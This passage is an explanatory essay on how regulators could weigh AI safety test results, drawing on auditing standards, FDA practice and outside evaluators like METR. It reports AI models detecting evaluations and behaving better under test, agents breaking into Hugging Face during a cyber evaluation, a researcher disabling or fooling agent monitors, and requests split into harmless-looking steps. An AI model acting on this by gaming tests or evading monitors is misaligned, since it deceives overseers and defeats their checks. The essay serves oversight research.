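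The Gujarat package cost about $1,300 per plant, including what plants spent on new pollution equipment. The researchers tentatively valued the cleaner air and water at $7,300 per plant, but that estimate depends on strong assumptions about the harm pollution does. They also followed the system for only two years, and warned that the back-checkers could eventually collude with the auditors.

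## How much should a submitted test result count?

The Gujarat reforms made auditors more honest, but even a test run honestly can miss a dangerous model. A regulator that receives a passing result still has to estimate how likely the model is to be unsafe. The likelihood depends on how often the test is wrong, whether the developer had other results it did not submit, and what it could gain by submitting a bad model or a false report.

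### What a pass is worth

Suppose that one model in ten is unsafe, and that a test passes 95% of safe models and 30% of unsafe ones. Out of 1,000 models, 900 are safe and 855 of those pass. The other 100 are unsafe and 30 of those pass. So 885 models pass, and 30 of them, or about 3.4%, are unsafe. A failure is stronger evidence than a pass. Of the 115 models that fail, 70, or about 61%, are unsafe.

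The general rule uses odds, meaning the number of unsafe models for each safe one:

odds after a pass = odds before × (pass rate of unsafe models ÷ pass rate of safe models)

Here the odds that the model is unsafe start at 1 to 9. A pass multiplies them by 30/95, or about 0.32, which gives about 1 to 28. A pass on a second, independent test multiplies them by 0.32 again, which lowers the chance that the model is unsafe to about 1.1%.

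The result depends heavily on the starting point. These illustrative figures use the same test throughout:

| Share of models that are unsafe | Chance of an unsafe model after one pass | After two independent passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 24% | 9% |

If half of all models are unsafe, a model with two passes is about as likely to be unsafe as an untested model would be if only one in ten were unsafe. It therefore makes sense to ask for more evidence when a model is far more capable than its predecessors, and less when it is a minor update.

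The 1.1% figure also assumes that the two tests make unrelated mistakes. If the second test misses the same problems as the first, the same 30 unsafe models pass both, and the figure stays at 3.4%. If the overlap is halfway between these extremes, an unsafe model that passed the first test has a 65% chance of passing the second, and the figure is about 2.3%.

Two evaluators can be independent of the developer and of each other and still run tests that miss the same problems. They may use the same public benchmark or prompting methods, or the developer may have given both the same limited access. A model that behaves well whenever it detects a test could pass any number of such tests. A regulator therefore learns more from a different kind of evidence, such as an attempt to break the safeguards or a record of incidents, than from another benchmark of the same type.

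### Picking the best of several results

Now suppose that a developer runs five of these tests, independent of each other, and submits any one pass. An unsafe model fails each test 70% of the time, so it fails all five 17% of the time (0.7⁵). The developer of an unsafe model therefore has a pass to submit 83% of the time. Nearly every safe model has one too, so the regulator learns very little from the pass. The chance that the model is unsafe falls only from 10% to 8.5%.

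If the developer had to submit all five results, one pass and four failures would make it more than 99% likely that the model was unsafe. Five passes would make the chance that it was unsafe roughly 1 in 3,000.

The developer can benefit from this without lying, by trying several prompting methods, scoring rules or model versions and submitting an accurate report of the most favourable combination.

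Registering tests in advance makes selective reporting harder. Before testing, the developer would tell the regulator the model version, the tasks, the tools, the computing power, the number of attempts allowed, and what counts as a pass. The FDA's special protocol assessments settle much of this for drug trials. The developer would then have to report every registered test, including any it abandoned. Both rules are necessary because a developer that only had to register could register five tests and submit the result of only one, and without a register the regulator could not tell whether a report was complete.

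Developers test their models constantly during training, and having to register every test might discourage them from looking for problems. A regulator could instead require developers to register only the final tests of the version they want to release, but still disclose any sign of danger they found earlier.

Unregistered tests are also easier to hide in AI than in medicine. A clinical trial involves hospitals and hundreds of patients, while a developer can run a benchmark overnight and delete the result. To detect this, the regulator would need records of computing use or a tip from an employee.

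### Who applies when the test can be wrong

The share of unsafe models among applicants also depends on the test, because a lenient test encourages developers with unsafe models to apply. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) analyses this using a company that knows whether its product works and a regulator that doesn't.

A company with a bad product pays the cost of applying whatever happens, and earns the reward only if the product passes by mistake. Its average profit is therefore:

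false-pass rate × reward − cost of applying

The company applies if the false-pass rate times the reward from approval exceeds the cost of applying. To deter it, the regulator needs a false-pass rate below the cost divided by the reward. If approval is worth $5 billion and applying costs $50 million, the rate must be below 1%.

Bates and colleagues give the example of a trial that costs $10 million and approves 5% of useless drugs and 80% of effective ones. If approval is worth $100 million, a company with a useless drug loses $5 million on average by applying, so it doesn't apply. If approval is worth $1 billion, the same company gains $40 million on average, so it applies. With 20 useless drugs for every effective one, 56% of the drugs approved by the same trial would then be useless.

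They also apply the condition to three simplified versions of the FDA's rules, assuming the final trials cost $50 million. The break-even profits below follow from their figures.

| Rule | Chance that a placebo wins approval | Profit at which a placebo breaks even | Average result if approval is worth $10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two trials, and both must succeed | 0.0625% | $80 billion | $44 million loss |
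| One trial with a stricter threshold | 0.5% | $10 billion | Breaks even |
| Two trials, and either may succeed | 4.94% | About $1 billion | $444 million gain |

The last rule is looser than the FDA's usual practice, but the agency approved the drug aducanumab after one trial with a statistically significant result and one without. The table leaves out lawsuits, damage to a company's reputation and insurers' reluctance to pay for a doubtful drug, all of which make bluffing less attractive. The answer also depends on the costs and profits. Tetenov, in an earlier analysis that Bates and colleagues cite, concluded that a false-pass rate of up to 15% would be low enough for an average drug.

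The illustrative AI test above would not deter a developer that knew its model was unsafe. With a false-pass rate of 30%, the developer would still make an average of $1.45 billion by applying. Requiring passes on four independent tests would cut the false-pass rate to 0.8%, just below the 1% limit, but would also reject 19% of safe models.

The cost of applying may also be much lower for AI. By the time a developer applies, it has already paid to train the model, so only the cost of testing and delay affects its decision. If that were $1 million, the false-pass rate would have to be below 0.02%. A subsidy has a similar effect. *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (2026) proposes that the regulator pay part of the cost of a trial. This could help small companies with good products, but if the regulator paid half of the $50 million, it would also need to halve the false-pass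 rate.

A more serious difficulty is that developers often don't know whether their models are safe. *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (Hossain, Chen and Chen, 2025) studies applicants that have only private beliefs about their products. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its model is safe, and it faces the four tests. Its chance of approval is about 9%. That chance is worth roughly $440 million on average and costs $50 million, so the developer applies. The 1% limit deters developers who are almost certain their model is unsafe, but not those with strong doubts.

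### Testing until the evidence looks good

A developer could also stop testing as soon as its results looked good. With an ordinary statistical test, this raises the false-pass rate much as picking one result out of five does. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) shows how a regulator can let applicants stop testing whenever they like without rewarding bad products.

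Their method gives the product a running score, like a gambler's stake, that starts at 1 and is multiplied after each result. The multipliers are chosen so that a bad product's score does not rise on average, no matter when the applicant stops testing. In the illustrative test, a pass would multiply the score by 95/30, or about 3.2, and a failure by 5/70, or about 0.07. An unsafe model passes 30% of the time, so its average multiplier is exactly 1.

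An unsafe model can still pass tests by luck, but its chance of ever reaching a score of 100 is at most 1 in 100. If approval is worth 100 times the cost of applying, as in the $5 billion example, that chance is low enough to deter a developer that knows its model is unsafe. Four passes in a row bring the score to 100. With one failure on the record, the developer needs seven passes.

Chugg and colleagues also allow partial rewards. The regulator divides the value of each reward by the score needed to earn it, and the sum of the results must not exceed the cost of applying. If applying costs $50 million, the regulator could permit a limited release worth $500 million at a score of 20, and a full release worth another $5 billion at a score of 200. Each release adds $25 million to the sum, which brings it to the $50 million limit.

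The method suits AI in one respect, because it assumes that the applicant pays once and can then repeat tests at no extra cost. But it works only if the regulator sees the failures, so it also needs registration and full reporting.

### When spot checks deter false reports

So far the submitted results have been true. A developer could also invent a result or change a failure into a pass. Whether it is worth doing so depends on the chance that the regulator checks the report, the chance that a check detects the lie, and the penalty. A false report doesn't pay if:

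chance of a check × chance of detection × penalty > gain from the false report

Suppose a false report is worth $100 million to the developer, and the regulator checks 10% of reports and detects half of the false ones it checks. A developer that files a false report then has a 5% chance of being caught, so the penalty must exceed $100 million ÷ 0.05, or $2 billion, to deter it. If the regulator checked half of the reports and detected 80% of the false ones it checked, a penalty of just over $250 million would be enough.

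The checks also have to be unpredictable. If a firm has an accurate list of planned inspections, like the leaked lists KPMG used, an audit that is not on the list has no chance of being checked.

If the law caps fines below $2 billion, a fine alone would not deter the false report in the first example, and a small developer or testing laboratory could not pay that much anyway. Losing access to the market can cost more than a fine. If a model earns $250 million a month in profit, a suspension of just over eight months costs the developer more than $2 billion.

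But a suspension also hurts customers who depend on the model, so the developer may doubt that the regulator would impose one. If the developer sees only a one in four chance of suspension, the suspension has to last more than 32 months to have the same effect. Refusing to review the company's next models, as the FDA can do with drug makers that submit false data, is easier to carry out because existing customers keep the models they already use. Penalties for individuals can also help, since the employee who changes a result usually receives only a small part of the company's gain.

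Neither fines nor suspensions deter a developer that honestly believes a faulty result. For that, the regulator needs checks that also reveal mistakes.

### Checks that change the numbers

Raw logs make a lie or a mistake easier to detect. The logs of an AI test consist of the prompts, the model's full responses and actions, the tools it had, the version of the model and the score for each attempt. A reviewer may be able to see from them that a run ended early because of a software fault, or that the model refused a task it could have done. A developer could edit the logs, or use an AI model to fake them convincingly, so the regulator should receive copies while the test is running. The regulator would also have to store them securely, because a log of a successful cyberattack or a biology test may contain dangerous information.

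Rerunning a sample of tests can reveal false results even if the logs look plausible. AI models may give different answers to the same prompt, so one mismatch proves little, and the regulator has to compare success rates. Suppose a developer reports that its model succeeds at 10% of dangerous tasks, but the true rate is 20%. If the regulator reruns 20 tasks, it will see about four successes, but a model with a true rate of 10% would get at least four 13% of the time. If it reruns 100 tasks, it will see about 20 successes, and a model with a true rate of 10% would get that many only about once in 500 times.

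A rerun repeats any flaw in the test. If the developer has trained the model on similar tasks, the model may pass without being safe. Suppose this raises the pass rate of unsafe models from 30% to 80%. The chance that a model that passes is unsafe then rises from 3.4% to 8.6%. Tests the developer has not seen can bring the pass rate of unsafe models back down. But if the evaluator runs them on the developer's own computers, the developer may be able to read the tasks. The regulator therefore needs either a secure place to test the model or a steady supply of new tasks.

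In witnessed testing, someone from the regulator or an outside body watches the test. This makes it much harder for the developer to invent results or leave out failures from that session. The witness can't see what the developer tried beforehand, and needs a way to confirm that the tested model is the one the developer will release. A witness who saw only an early test of MCAS, for example, would not have known about the later, more powerful version.

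### How auditors use other people's work

Financial auditors have long had rules for relying on evidence from the company they audit. Many large companies have internal auditors, employees who check the company's controls and accounts for its board. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) lets the outside auditor use some of their work under its standard *ISA 610 (Revised 2013), Using the Work of Internal Auditors* (2013).

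Before using internal auditors' work, the outside auditor must decide whether they are objective and competent, and whether they work systematically, with quality control. If any of these is missing, the auditor may not use the work, so great skill does not make up for a lack of objectivity. Having internal auditors report to managers instead of the board significantly threatens their objectivity.

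Employees with operational duties usually don't qualify as internal auditors. Their checks count as part of the company's own controls, which the outside auditor has to test. By this standard, a regulator could not simply rely on a safety team that helps to build the model or answers to the executives who want to release it.

Even when the internal auditors qualify, the outside auditor keeps sole responsibility for the opinion and makes all the significant judgements. The more judgement a task needs, and the higher the risk of a serious error, the more of the work the outside auditor must do directly. For example, if customers' unpaid bills are a high-risk area, an internal auditor may check how overdue the bills are, but the outside auditor must decide whether the company has set aside enough money for bills that customers will never pay. Similarly, a developer's staff could count the tasks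 a model solved, while the regulator decided whether the tasks were hard enough to support a claim of safety.

The outside auditor must also repeat some of the internal auditors' work, on the same items or similar ones. The IAASB considers this more persuasive than interviewing the internal auditors, watching them or reading their files. It expects auditors to concentrate on the areas that involve the most judgement and the highest risk.

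The US rules are similar. Under AS 2605 in *Auditing Standards of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board*, internal auditors' work alone is never enough when the amounts are material and either the risk or the subjectivity is high. For less material items with low risk and little subjectivity, such as prepaid expenses, the outside auditor may decide not to test directly. Under another standard, auditors should not assume that an error or fraud they have found is an isolated case. A regulator that finds one false benchmark result should likewise reconsider the developer's other results.

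The PCAOB also has a rule for re-audits. The new auditor may read the previous firm's files, but these are not a sufficient basis for its own opinion. Likewise, an AI evaluator that only reads someone else's report has not run a second test. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, describe METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk that its models could sabotage its work. METR relied mainly on the company's responses to detailed assumptions, and did not directly inspect the sensitive evidence behind them. Such a review can find faulty reasoning, but it offers little protection if the company gives a wrong answer.

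A different standard, IAASB's *International Standard on Auditing 620 Using the Work of an Auditor's Expert* (ISA 620), covers experts whom the auditor brings in, such as a property valuer. It requires the auditor to consider whether the expert's conclusions are reasonable and fit the other evidence, examine important assumptions and methods, and check that important source data are relevant, complete and accurate. An FAA official who followed this rule would have asked where the four-second estimate of pilots' reactions came from. IAASB (2026) made narrow amendments to the standard to fit new ethics rules on outside experts, and these apply to audits of periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026.

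These rules are based on professional experience rather than experiments, and some are old. The IIA's *IIA Comments in Response to the Request for Public Comment* (2026), a letter from the internal auditors' professional body, complains that AS 2605 is still largely in its 2003 form and has no framework for judging evidence produced with AI tools. The IIA wants outside auditors to judge internal auditors against the IIA's own standards, which would benefit its members. But it accepts that "reliance is not delegation" and that the outside auditor must remain responsible for the audit opinion.

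### Where the calculations fail for AI

Nobody knows how often safe and unsafe AI models pass tests. In a drug trial, researchers assign patients at random, so statisticians can calculate how often a useless drug would succeed by luck. AI tests have no equivalent of a placebo. Researchers could train models with known dangerous behaviour and count how many a test catches, but faults that arise by accident may be harder to find. There are also few frontier models, so a regulator would learn about a test's errors slowly.

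Bates and colleagues assume that the applicant takes no hidden action that affects the result. AI developers can take many, such as training a model on tasks that resemble the test. Even if the developer is honest, the model may act differently when it detects a test. In either case, the false-pass rate could be far above the regulator's estimate, and a developer could profit from applying when the formula implies that applying would be unprofitable.

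The formulas for screening and deterrence also assume that a developer earns nothing without approval. A company that can use an unapproved model for its own research or software development already has part of the reward, so losing access to the market costs it less. The formulas also include only the developer's gains and losses, not the harm to everyone else. A 1% chance of an unsafe model may be acceptable if the worst outcome is faulty software that customers can fix, but not if the model could help someone start an epidemic.

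Finally, a test result becomes less reliable over time. Gomez and colleagues judge that assurance about a model's behaviour goes out of date faster than assurance about a company's security systems or governance, because users find new jailbreaks and better ways to prompt the model. A regulator could give each result an expiry date and require new tests sooner if the developer changes the model or gives it new tools.

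## Why is a general-purpose AI model harder to clear than a drug or an aircraft?

When the FDA reviews a drug, it knows what the product is, which disease it should treat and what counts as success. The FAA knows much the same about an aircraft. A regulator of frontier AI would have to settle these questions for a product that has no single purpose, can change every few weeks and may behave differently during testing.

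### The debate over an "FDA for AI"

Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell asked in *An FDA for AI?* (2024) whether premarket clearance would suit frontier models. They thought one of its main benefits would carry over. A regulator usually demands stronger evidence than a company would demand of itself, so companies test more and follow the regulator's methods more closely. Salvador (2024) is more optimistic in *Certified Safe*, and argues that a regulator could check developers at each stage of their existing process, from planning through training and testing to release. Few companies can afford to train a frontier model, so there would be few applications to review.

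Carpenter and Ezell also identified four difficulties with simply copying the FDA. Some have eased since then and others have grown.

| Difficulty raised in 2024 | Why drugs are easier | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Defining the product | A drug has a fixed formula | Still unsettled |
| Deep uncertainty about harms | Doctors know what most side effects look like | Experts can test for some cyber risks, but many other harms remain hard to foresee |
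| Harm that spreads | Most side effects stop with the patient | Harm has already spread from a test to an outside company |
| Many parties involved | One company usually answers for the drug | Few companies train frontier models, but many others adapt them and connect them to tools |

They did not rule out clearance. They thought that experience with other AI rules, and better tests, could help to overcome these problems.

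The idea has since moved into mainstream politics. In spring 2026 Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, suggested vetting new models "just like an FDA drug", according to Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026). The president's executive order in June instead set up a voluntary review and disclaimed any mandatory licensing. In October Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, called for an FDA-style approval system, according to Shibu's *He Helped Create Modern AI* (2026). The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (2026) expects that industry and government could instead settle on a regulator modelled on FINRA, the industry body that supervises US stockbrokers.

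Opponents think clearance would do more harm than good. Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* gives the example of propranolol, a heart drug that the FDA approved three years after it became available in Europe. The article argues that delaying a frontier model could do even more harm, because it would hold back medicine, cybersecurity and many other fields at once. It adds that drug development takes 10 to 15 years, while a model often lasts 10 to 15 months.

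Companies spend most of the years it takes to bring a drug to market on research and trials, so comparing those years with the time available to clear an AI model is misleading. The FDA's own review of a standard drug takes about a year. Even that would be far too long for an AI model, but most tests of a model are much quicker than a clinical trial, and the voluntary US review allows only 30 days. The harm from delay is a stronger argument than the difference in timescales, and it supports limiting clearance to a few models and a few severe risks.

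Clearance also faces legal obstacles in the US. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, expect courts to permit a licensing scheme for model releases even if constitutional free speech protections apply to AI, but they think Congress would first have to pass a law. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, also discussed in an interview with Lawfare why the executive branch lacks clear authority to make vetting mandatory.

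### No single use and no agreed endpoint

A drug trial can have an endpoint because the drug has a stated use. The AI Now Institute's *What Does the FDA Do* argues that the FDA's approach may be a poor fit for general-purpose models because nobody knows the full range of their uses. The same model may draft a contract, advise a patient and look for flaws in a bank's software, and good results in one task are little evidence of safety in another.

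A poorly chosen endpoint can also make an unsafe product seem safe. In 1937 an American drug company's laboratory cleared a new liquid medicine after checking its flavour, appearance and fragrance. The medicine contained a poison used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. Salvador recounts that Congress responded the next year by requiring companies to give the FDA evidence of safety before selling a new drug.

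A regulator can avoid defining safety in general by clearing models only for named severe risks. Just Security argues that this is already feasible for cyberattacks, because a model either exploits a software flaw or doesn't. Tests of whether a model helps with biological weapons or encourages self-harm are more contested. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that the US government set hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, each with its own required safeguards, as it already does for nuclear facilities and biology laboratories.

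Clearing a model only for specific risks is a good answer to the problem of endpoints. The FDA also approves a drug only for particular uses, though doctors may then prescribe it for others. The main danger is that the public will take "cleared for cyber risk" to mean "safe", so a certificate should list what the regulator did not assess.

The regulator would still have to decide how much risk to accept. Aircraft engineers work to a standard of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) points out that no major jurisdiction has set an acceptable failure rate for high-risk AI, and that many uses have no accident record to base a rate on.

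Testing alone cannot confirm a very low failure rate. If a model passes all of *n* independent tests, the regulator can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Passing 3,000 tests would therefore support a limit of 1 in 1,000, but a limit of 1 in 1 billion would take 3 billion tests. Aircraft makers can't run that many tests either, so they calculate the risk from the failure rates of individual parts. Nobody knows how to do the equivalent for a large AI model.

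### Harms that nobody has listed

If a new drug damages the liver, doctors can recognise and measure the damage, so the regulator mainly has to estimate how often it will happen. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that frontier AI poses a deeper problem, because analysts can't list everything that could go wrong, let alone say how likely it is. Lists of named risks, and tests that try to provoke harmful behaviour, cover only the kinds of harm that someone has thought of.

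A regulator could at least make the list longer. Every year the US Treasury sets out a hypothetical terrorist attack and requires all but the smallest insurers to estimate what it would cost them. In the 2026 scenario, a hijacked cargo plane destroys data centres in Virginia and a cyberattack hits a large cloud provider. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) proposes a similar exercise for AI.

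The terrorism programme costs $4 million to $7 million a year, so an AI version would be cheap to try. It could help a regulator choose what to test, but it would be less useful for showing whether a particular model was safe, because insurers have no record of AI catastrophes to check their estimates against.

### Tests and thresholds that age

Cancer researchers have measured survival for decades, but AI benchmarks quickly become outdated. According to Salvador, no model trained before 2020 did much better than random guessing on MMLU, a popular multiple-choice test of knowledge. By 2024 the best model scored 90%, about the same as specialists answering questions in their own fields. When every new model scores that high, the test can no longer tell us much about how they differ. For this reason, *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) describes audits before release as a moving target.

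The rule that decides which models need clearance also becomes outdated. Many proposals require clearance above a threshold of training computation, such as 10²⁶ operations. Salvador cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations 32 months later, using a sixteenth of the computation and without needing clearance. If the regulator lowered the threshold to catch such models, it would eventually receive far more applications than it could review properly.

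The June executive order instead tells the National Security Agency and other bodies to develop a classified test of cyber capabilities and decide which scores make a model subject to review. Cheaper training doesn't undermine this kind of threshold, but someone has to test a model to find out whether the rule covers it. In late July it was still unclear what would count as a frontier model (Hess, 2026, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*).

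Lawmakers can leave room for better tests by specifying in law the harm to be prevented and letting the regulator choose the tests. Mark and Scher warn that even an agency's rule-making may be too slow for AI. The agency could instead agree on tests with each developer, as the FDA agrees on endpoints with drug companies. Developers would then be less sure which tests next year's model will have to pass. But fixed standards can go badly out of date, as happened when the FAA relied on an estimate of pilots' reactions that dated from 1968 or earlier.

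### Changes after clearance

Every tablet of an approved drug should contain the same compound, but an AI developer can change how a product behaves without retraining the model, for example by editing its standing instructions, loosening a filter or giving it a new tool. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They want every finding to come with the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse automatically when an important condition changes.

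If every small change cancelled a certificate, though, developers would need a new one almost constantly. Under a law passed in 2022, the manufacturer of a medical device that uses AI can submit a plan to the FDA listing the changes it expects to make, explaining how it will test them and assessing their risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Other changes that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness still need one.

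A frontier developer's plan might cover stricter filters or a cheaper version of the model that passes the same tests, but exclude a payment tool or permission for the model to work unsupervised for days.

Such plans work only if the developer can predict its changes. DHInsights (2026) reports that in 2026 the FDA asked for comments on what to do when developers of generative AI tools can't do this. The FDA also asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. If the FDA is unsure how to handle this for medical devices, a regulator of general-purpose models will find it even harder.

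The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI medical devices considers how independently a device acts and how much a wrong output would matter. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports that approach but recommends refinements. A regulator of frontier AI could sort changes to a model the same way and require a new review for any change that makes the model much more independent or lets it take more consequential actions.

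Monitoring helps only if the regulator can act on the results, and the AI Now Institute notes that the FDA's power drops significantly once a drug is on the market. An AI regulator could order a developer to switch off a model that runs on the developer's own servers, but it could not recall a model once people had downloaded its weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Developers should therefore have to provide stronger evidence before publishing a model's weights than before offering the same model as an online service.

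### When one component stands in for the company

A regulator that tracks every change to one model can still misjudge the company that runs it. Brundage and colleagues describe four ways in which an accurate finding about one part of a company can mislead people about the whole.

An auditor may examine a company's most visible or best-behaved system and overlook the others, a problem called portfolio blindness. For example, a public chatbot might pass every test while employees use a more capable research version with fewer restrictions and access to the company's code. The chatbot's certificate would be accurate, but it wouldn't cover the research version, which poses the greater risk.

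Configuration drift means that the system in use no longer matches the one the auditor tested. For example, an auditor might test a model behind a strict filter, which the developer later relaxes for some customers. The model hasn't changed, but the test result no longer applies to those customers.

Safe components can also form an unsafe system. A model may refuse a harmful request in a chat but help with it when other software splits it into small steps that look harmless. Similarly, a sensor fault on the 737 MAX became far more dangerous once Boeing had connected the sensor to MCAS. Conversely, strong controls can make a model with worrying abilities fairly safe to use.

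Boundary mismatch is an error about security. A company may protect its public service with logins, usage limits and monitoring, but leave stored copies of the model poorly guarded. Someone who stole a copy could run it without those protections. According to Brundage and colleagues, thieves have already taken AI research secrets from at least two frontier companies.

Regulators of drugs and aircraft reduce such errors by looking beyond the product. The FDA inspects factories, and the FAA certifies production separately from design. For frontier AI, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine a company's computing hardware and decision-making as well as its models. Unexplained use of computing power, for instance, could point to an undisclosed model. Auditors need much more access for this than for testing one model, so Brundage and colleagues propose levels of assurance that show how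 far people can rely on an audit.

### Models that recognise a test

Patients who know they are taking a real drug may report feeling better, so researchers often hide which patients receive the drug and which receive a placebo. In an AI evaluation, the model itself may detect the test and behave better than it does in ordinary use, as Volkswagen's cars did in emissions tests.

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) reports how well models can tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

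Models also behave differently depending on who seems to be asking. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, 2026) describes an August study by Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, that changed the user's identity while keeping the tasks the same. The effects were small on average, but when the user appeared to be an AI company's employee, models' answers tended to be more cautious and their reasoning longer and more critical. The written reasoning of older models sometimes showed that they had recognised the person. According to Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, such recognition is no longer visible in newer models, and the field doesn't really know how to solve the problem.

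A model's ability to recognise tests mainly weakens reassuring results, since a model that refuses to break into a computer system during a test may not refuse in real use. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that evaluators need to sample a model's behaviour in conditions it doesn't recognise as a test. Steinhardt objected that random samples of real use don't reveal new problems before they happen. A regulator could use samples to check whether the model behaves as it did in the tests, much as Europe's road tests check laboratory results. It could still rely on tests for dangers too rare to appear in a sample. Before a first clearance, the public isn't yet using the model, so the samples would have to come from the developer's own staff or a small trial release.

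### Risk before release

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. A ban on selling uncleared models would not have prevented this, because OpenAI was testing the agents, not selling them.

Clearance tied to market entry also does not cover models that a developer uses only internally, or models stolen before release. It might increase the risks from internal use and theft, because a developer that expects a refusal could keep a dangerous model for its own research.

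Regulators in other industries control some risks before a product goes on sale. The FDA can stop a drug trial before the first volunteer takes the drug. US nuclear developers need permission to build a reactor as well as a licence to operate it. Mark and Scher consider similar controls for AI, with separate approval for training a model, publishing its weights and offering it online.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests introducing such controls gradually. Developers would begin by telling the government about planned training runs. Later they might have to submit a risk assessment, and eventually they might need permission, as companies do for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments.

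Salvador would require developers to get permission before starting any training run above a large computing threshold. The developer would submit its timetable, its security measures and an estimate of how the model's capabilities would grow. During training, the regulator would set the requirements for release, and the developer would plan experiments to show that the model met them.

Before training, there is no model to test. The regulator can inspect the company's security and question its forecast, but the model may turn out much more capable than anyone expected. Permission to train should therefore not count as evidence that a model is safe to release. The rules would also be hard to enforce. Salvador lists unauthorised internal use among the main challenges and recommends stronger protection for whistleblowers.

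Each additional permission also causes delay and gives officials more power over companies. The Cato Institute (2026) argues that an FDA for AI would probably punish companies the government dislikes. It notes that the White House invoked export controls after Anthropic decided to widen access to its Fable and Mythos models, even though the executive order had described its review as voluntary.

A narrower rule could copy the FDA's clinical hold. Developers would notify the regulator before a high-risk test or widespread internal use and explain how they would contain the model. They could go ahead after a short, fixed period unless the regulator objected. The regulator could stop a poorly isolated test without deciding whether the model should ever go on sale.

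## What can outside evaluators of frontier AI vouch for today?

A regulator can stop a badly isolated test only if it knows about the test, and much of what outsiders know about frontier developers' internal work comes from a small group of evaluators. The best known are METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that studies whether developers could lose control of their AI agents, and Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests whether models deceive the people supervising them. The UK's AISI does similar work as part of the government, while SecureBio specialises in biology and Irregular in cyberattacks. Larger firms are joining them. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the consultancy Accenture now also evaluates its models and practices.

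### Time, access, payment and control

In a survey of the field, Brundage and colleagues found that most outside assessments at the end of 2025 relied on public information and on products that anyone could use. Developers that offered more access could strongly influence when an assessment happened, what it covered and what the assessor published.

METR has disclosed more than most evaluators about the terms it works under, and those terms have changed a great deal. In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR said that its work on GPT-4 and an early version of Claude should not be considered an audit. It had worked under non-disclosure agreements, with no right to tell outsiders what it found and no formal assurance that its findings would affect the release. By 2025 it was publishing its results, but still depended on the developer's word for some of them. When it tested GPT-5, it asked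 OpenAI to fill in an "assurance checklist", and the answers made it more confident that its measurements were not misleading, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025).

A test just before release can still be quite limited. METR wanted to know whether Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, would dramatically speed up Anthropic's research, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. METR had 10 business days of API access, which let it send prompts to the model as a customer's software would. It gave the model five tasks, including a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible.

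METR drafted the published summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text. METR (2026) also said it had not checked whether the model complied with any threshold in Anthropic's policies or whether the model was aligned, so a regulator couldn't use this test as evidence on either question.

Anthropic did not pay for the work. METR is funded mainly by donations and accepts no money from AI companies or from donors employed by frontier developers, though it uses large amounts of free tokens, the units in which developers measure and charge for model use. According to METR's *Updates*, it secured about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026.

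These rules remove the incentive to be lenient that auditors have when the audited firm pays them. But METR still needs the developer's permission for access, and a company that dislikes one report can offer less access for the next. It's also unclear whether donations could fund regular audits of every frontier developer. Accenture has a different potential conflict of interest because it sells consulting, as Enron's auditor did. A regulator would want to know how much other business Accenture does with Anthropic.

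### Evaluators inside the companies

In 2026 METR began to examine how companies use their models internally. From mid-February to mid-March it ran a pilot study of whether AI agents might deliberately cause harm inside the companies that build them. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. According to METR's announcement, they let it test internal models and read the models' written reasoning. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company could then approve what non-public evidence to disclose.

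Even when companies have approval rights of this kind, evaluators can tell readers whether important information was redacted. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where it explicitly noted otherwise.

Inside access can also reveal weaknesses that API testing would miss. In March, a METR researcher finished three weeks of work at Anthropic testing the software that monitors the company's AI agents for severe misbehaviour. Playing the part of a misbehaving agent, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But according to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also been able to read the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR concluded that it would be very hard for current models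 to disable or fool the monitors as the researcher did. In October, METR published a similar test at OpenAI, carried out with an employee of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. That test also found new vulnerabilities.

That month Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". It says it wants evaluators to understand its systems nearly as well as it does and to hold no equity in the company. Anthropic had also signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Apart from government testing, though, the depth of access still depends mainly on what each developer agrees to.

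### Four levels of assurance

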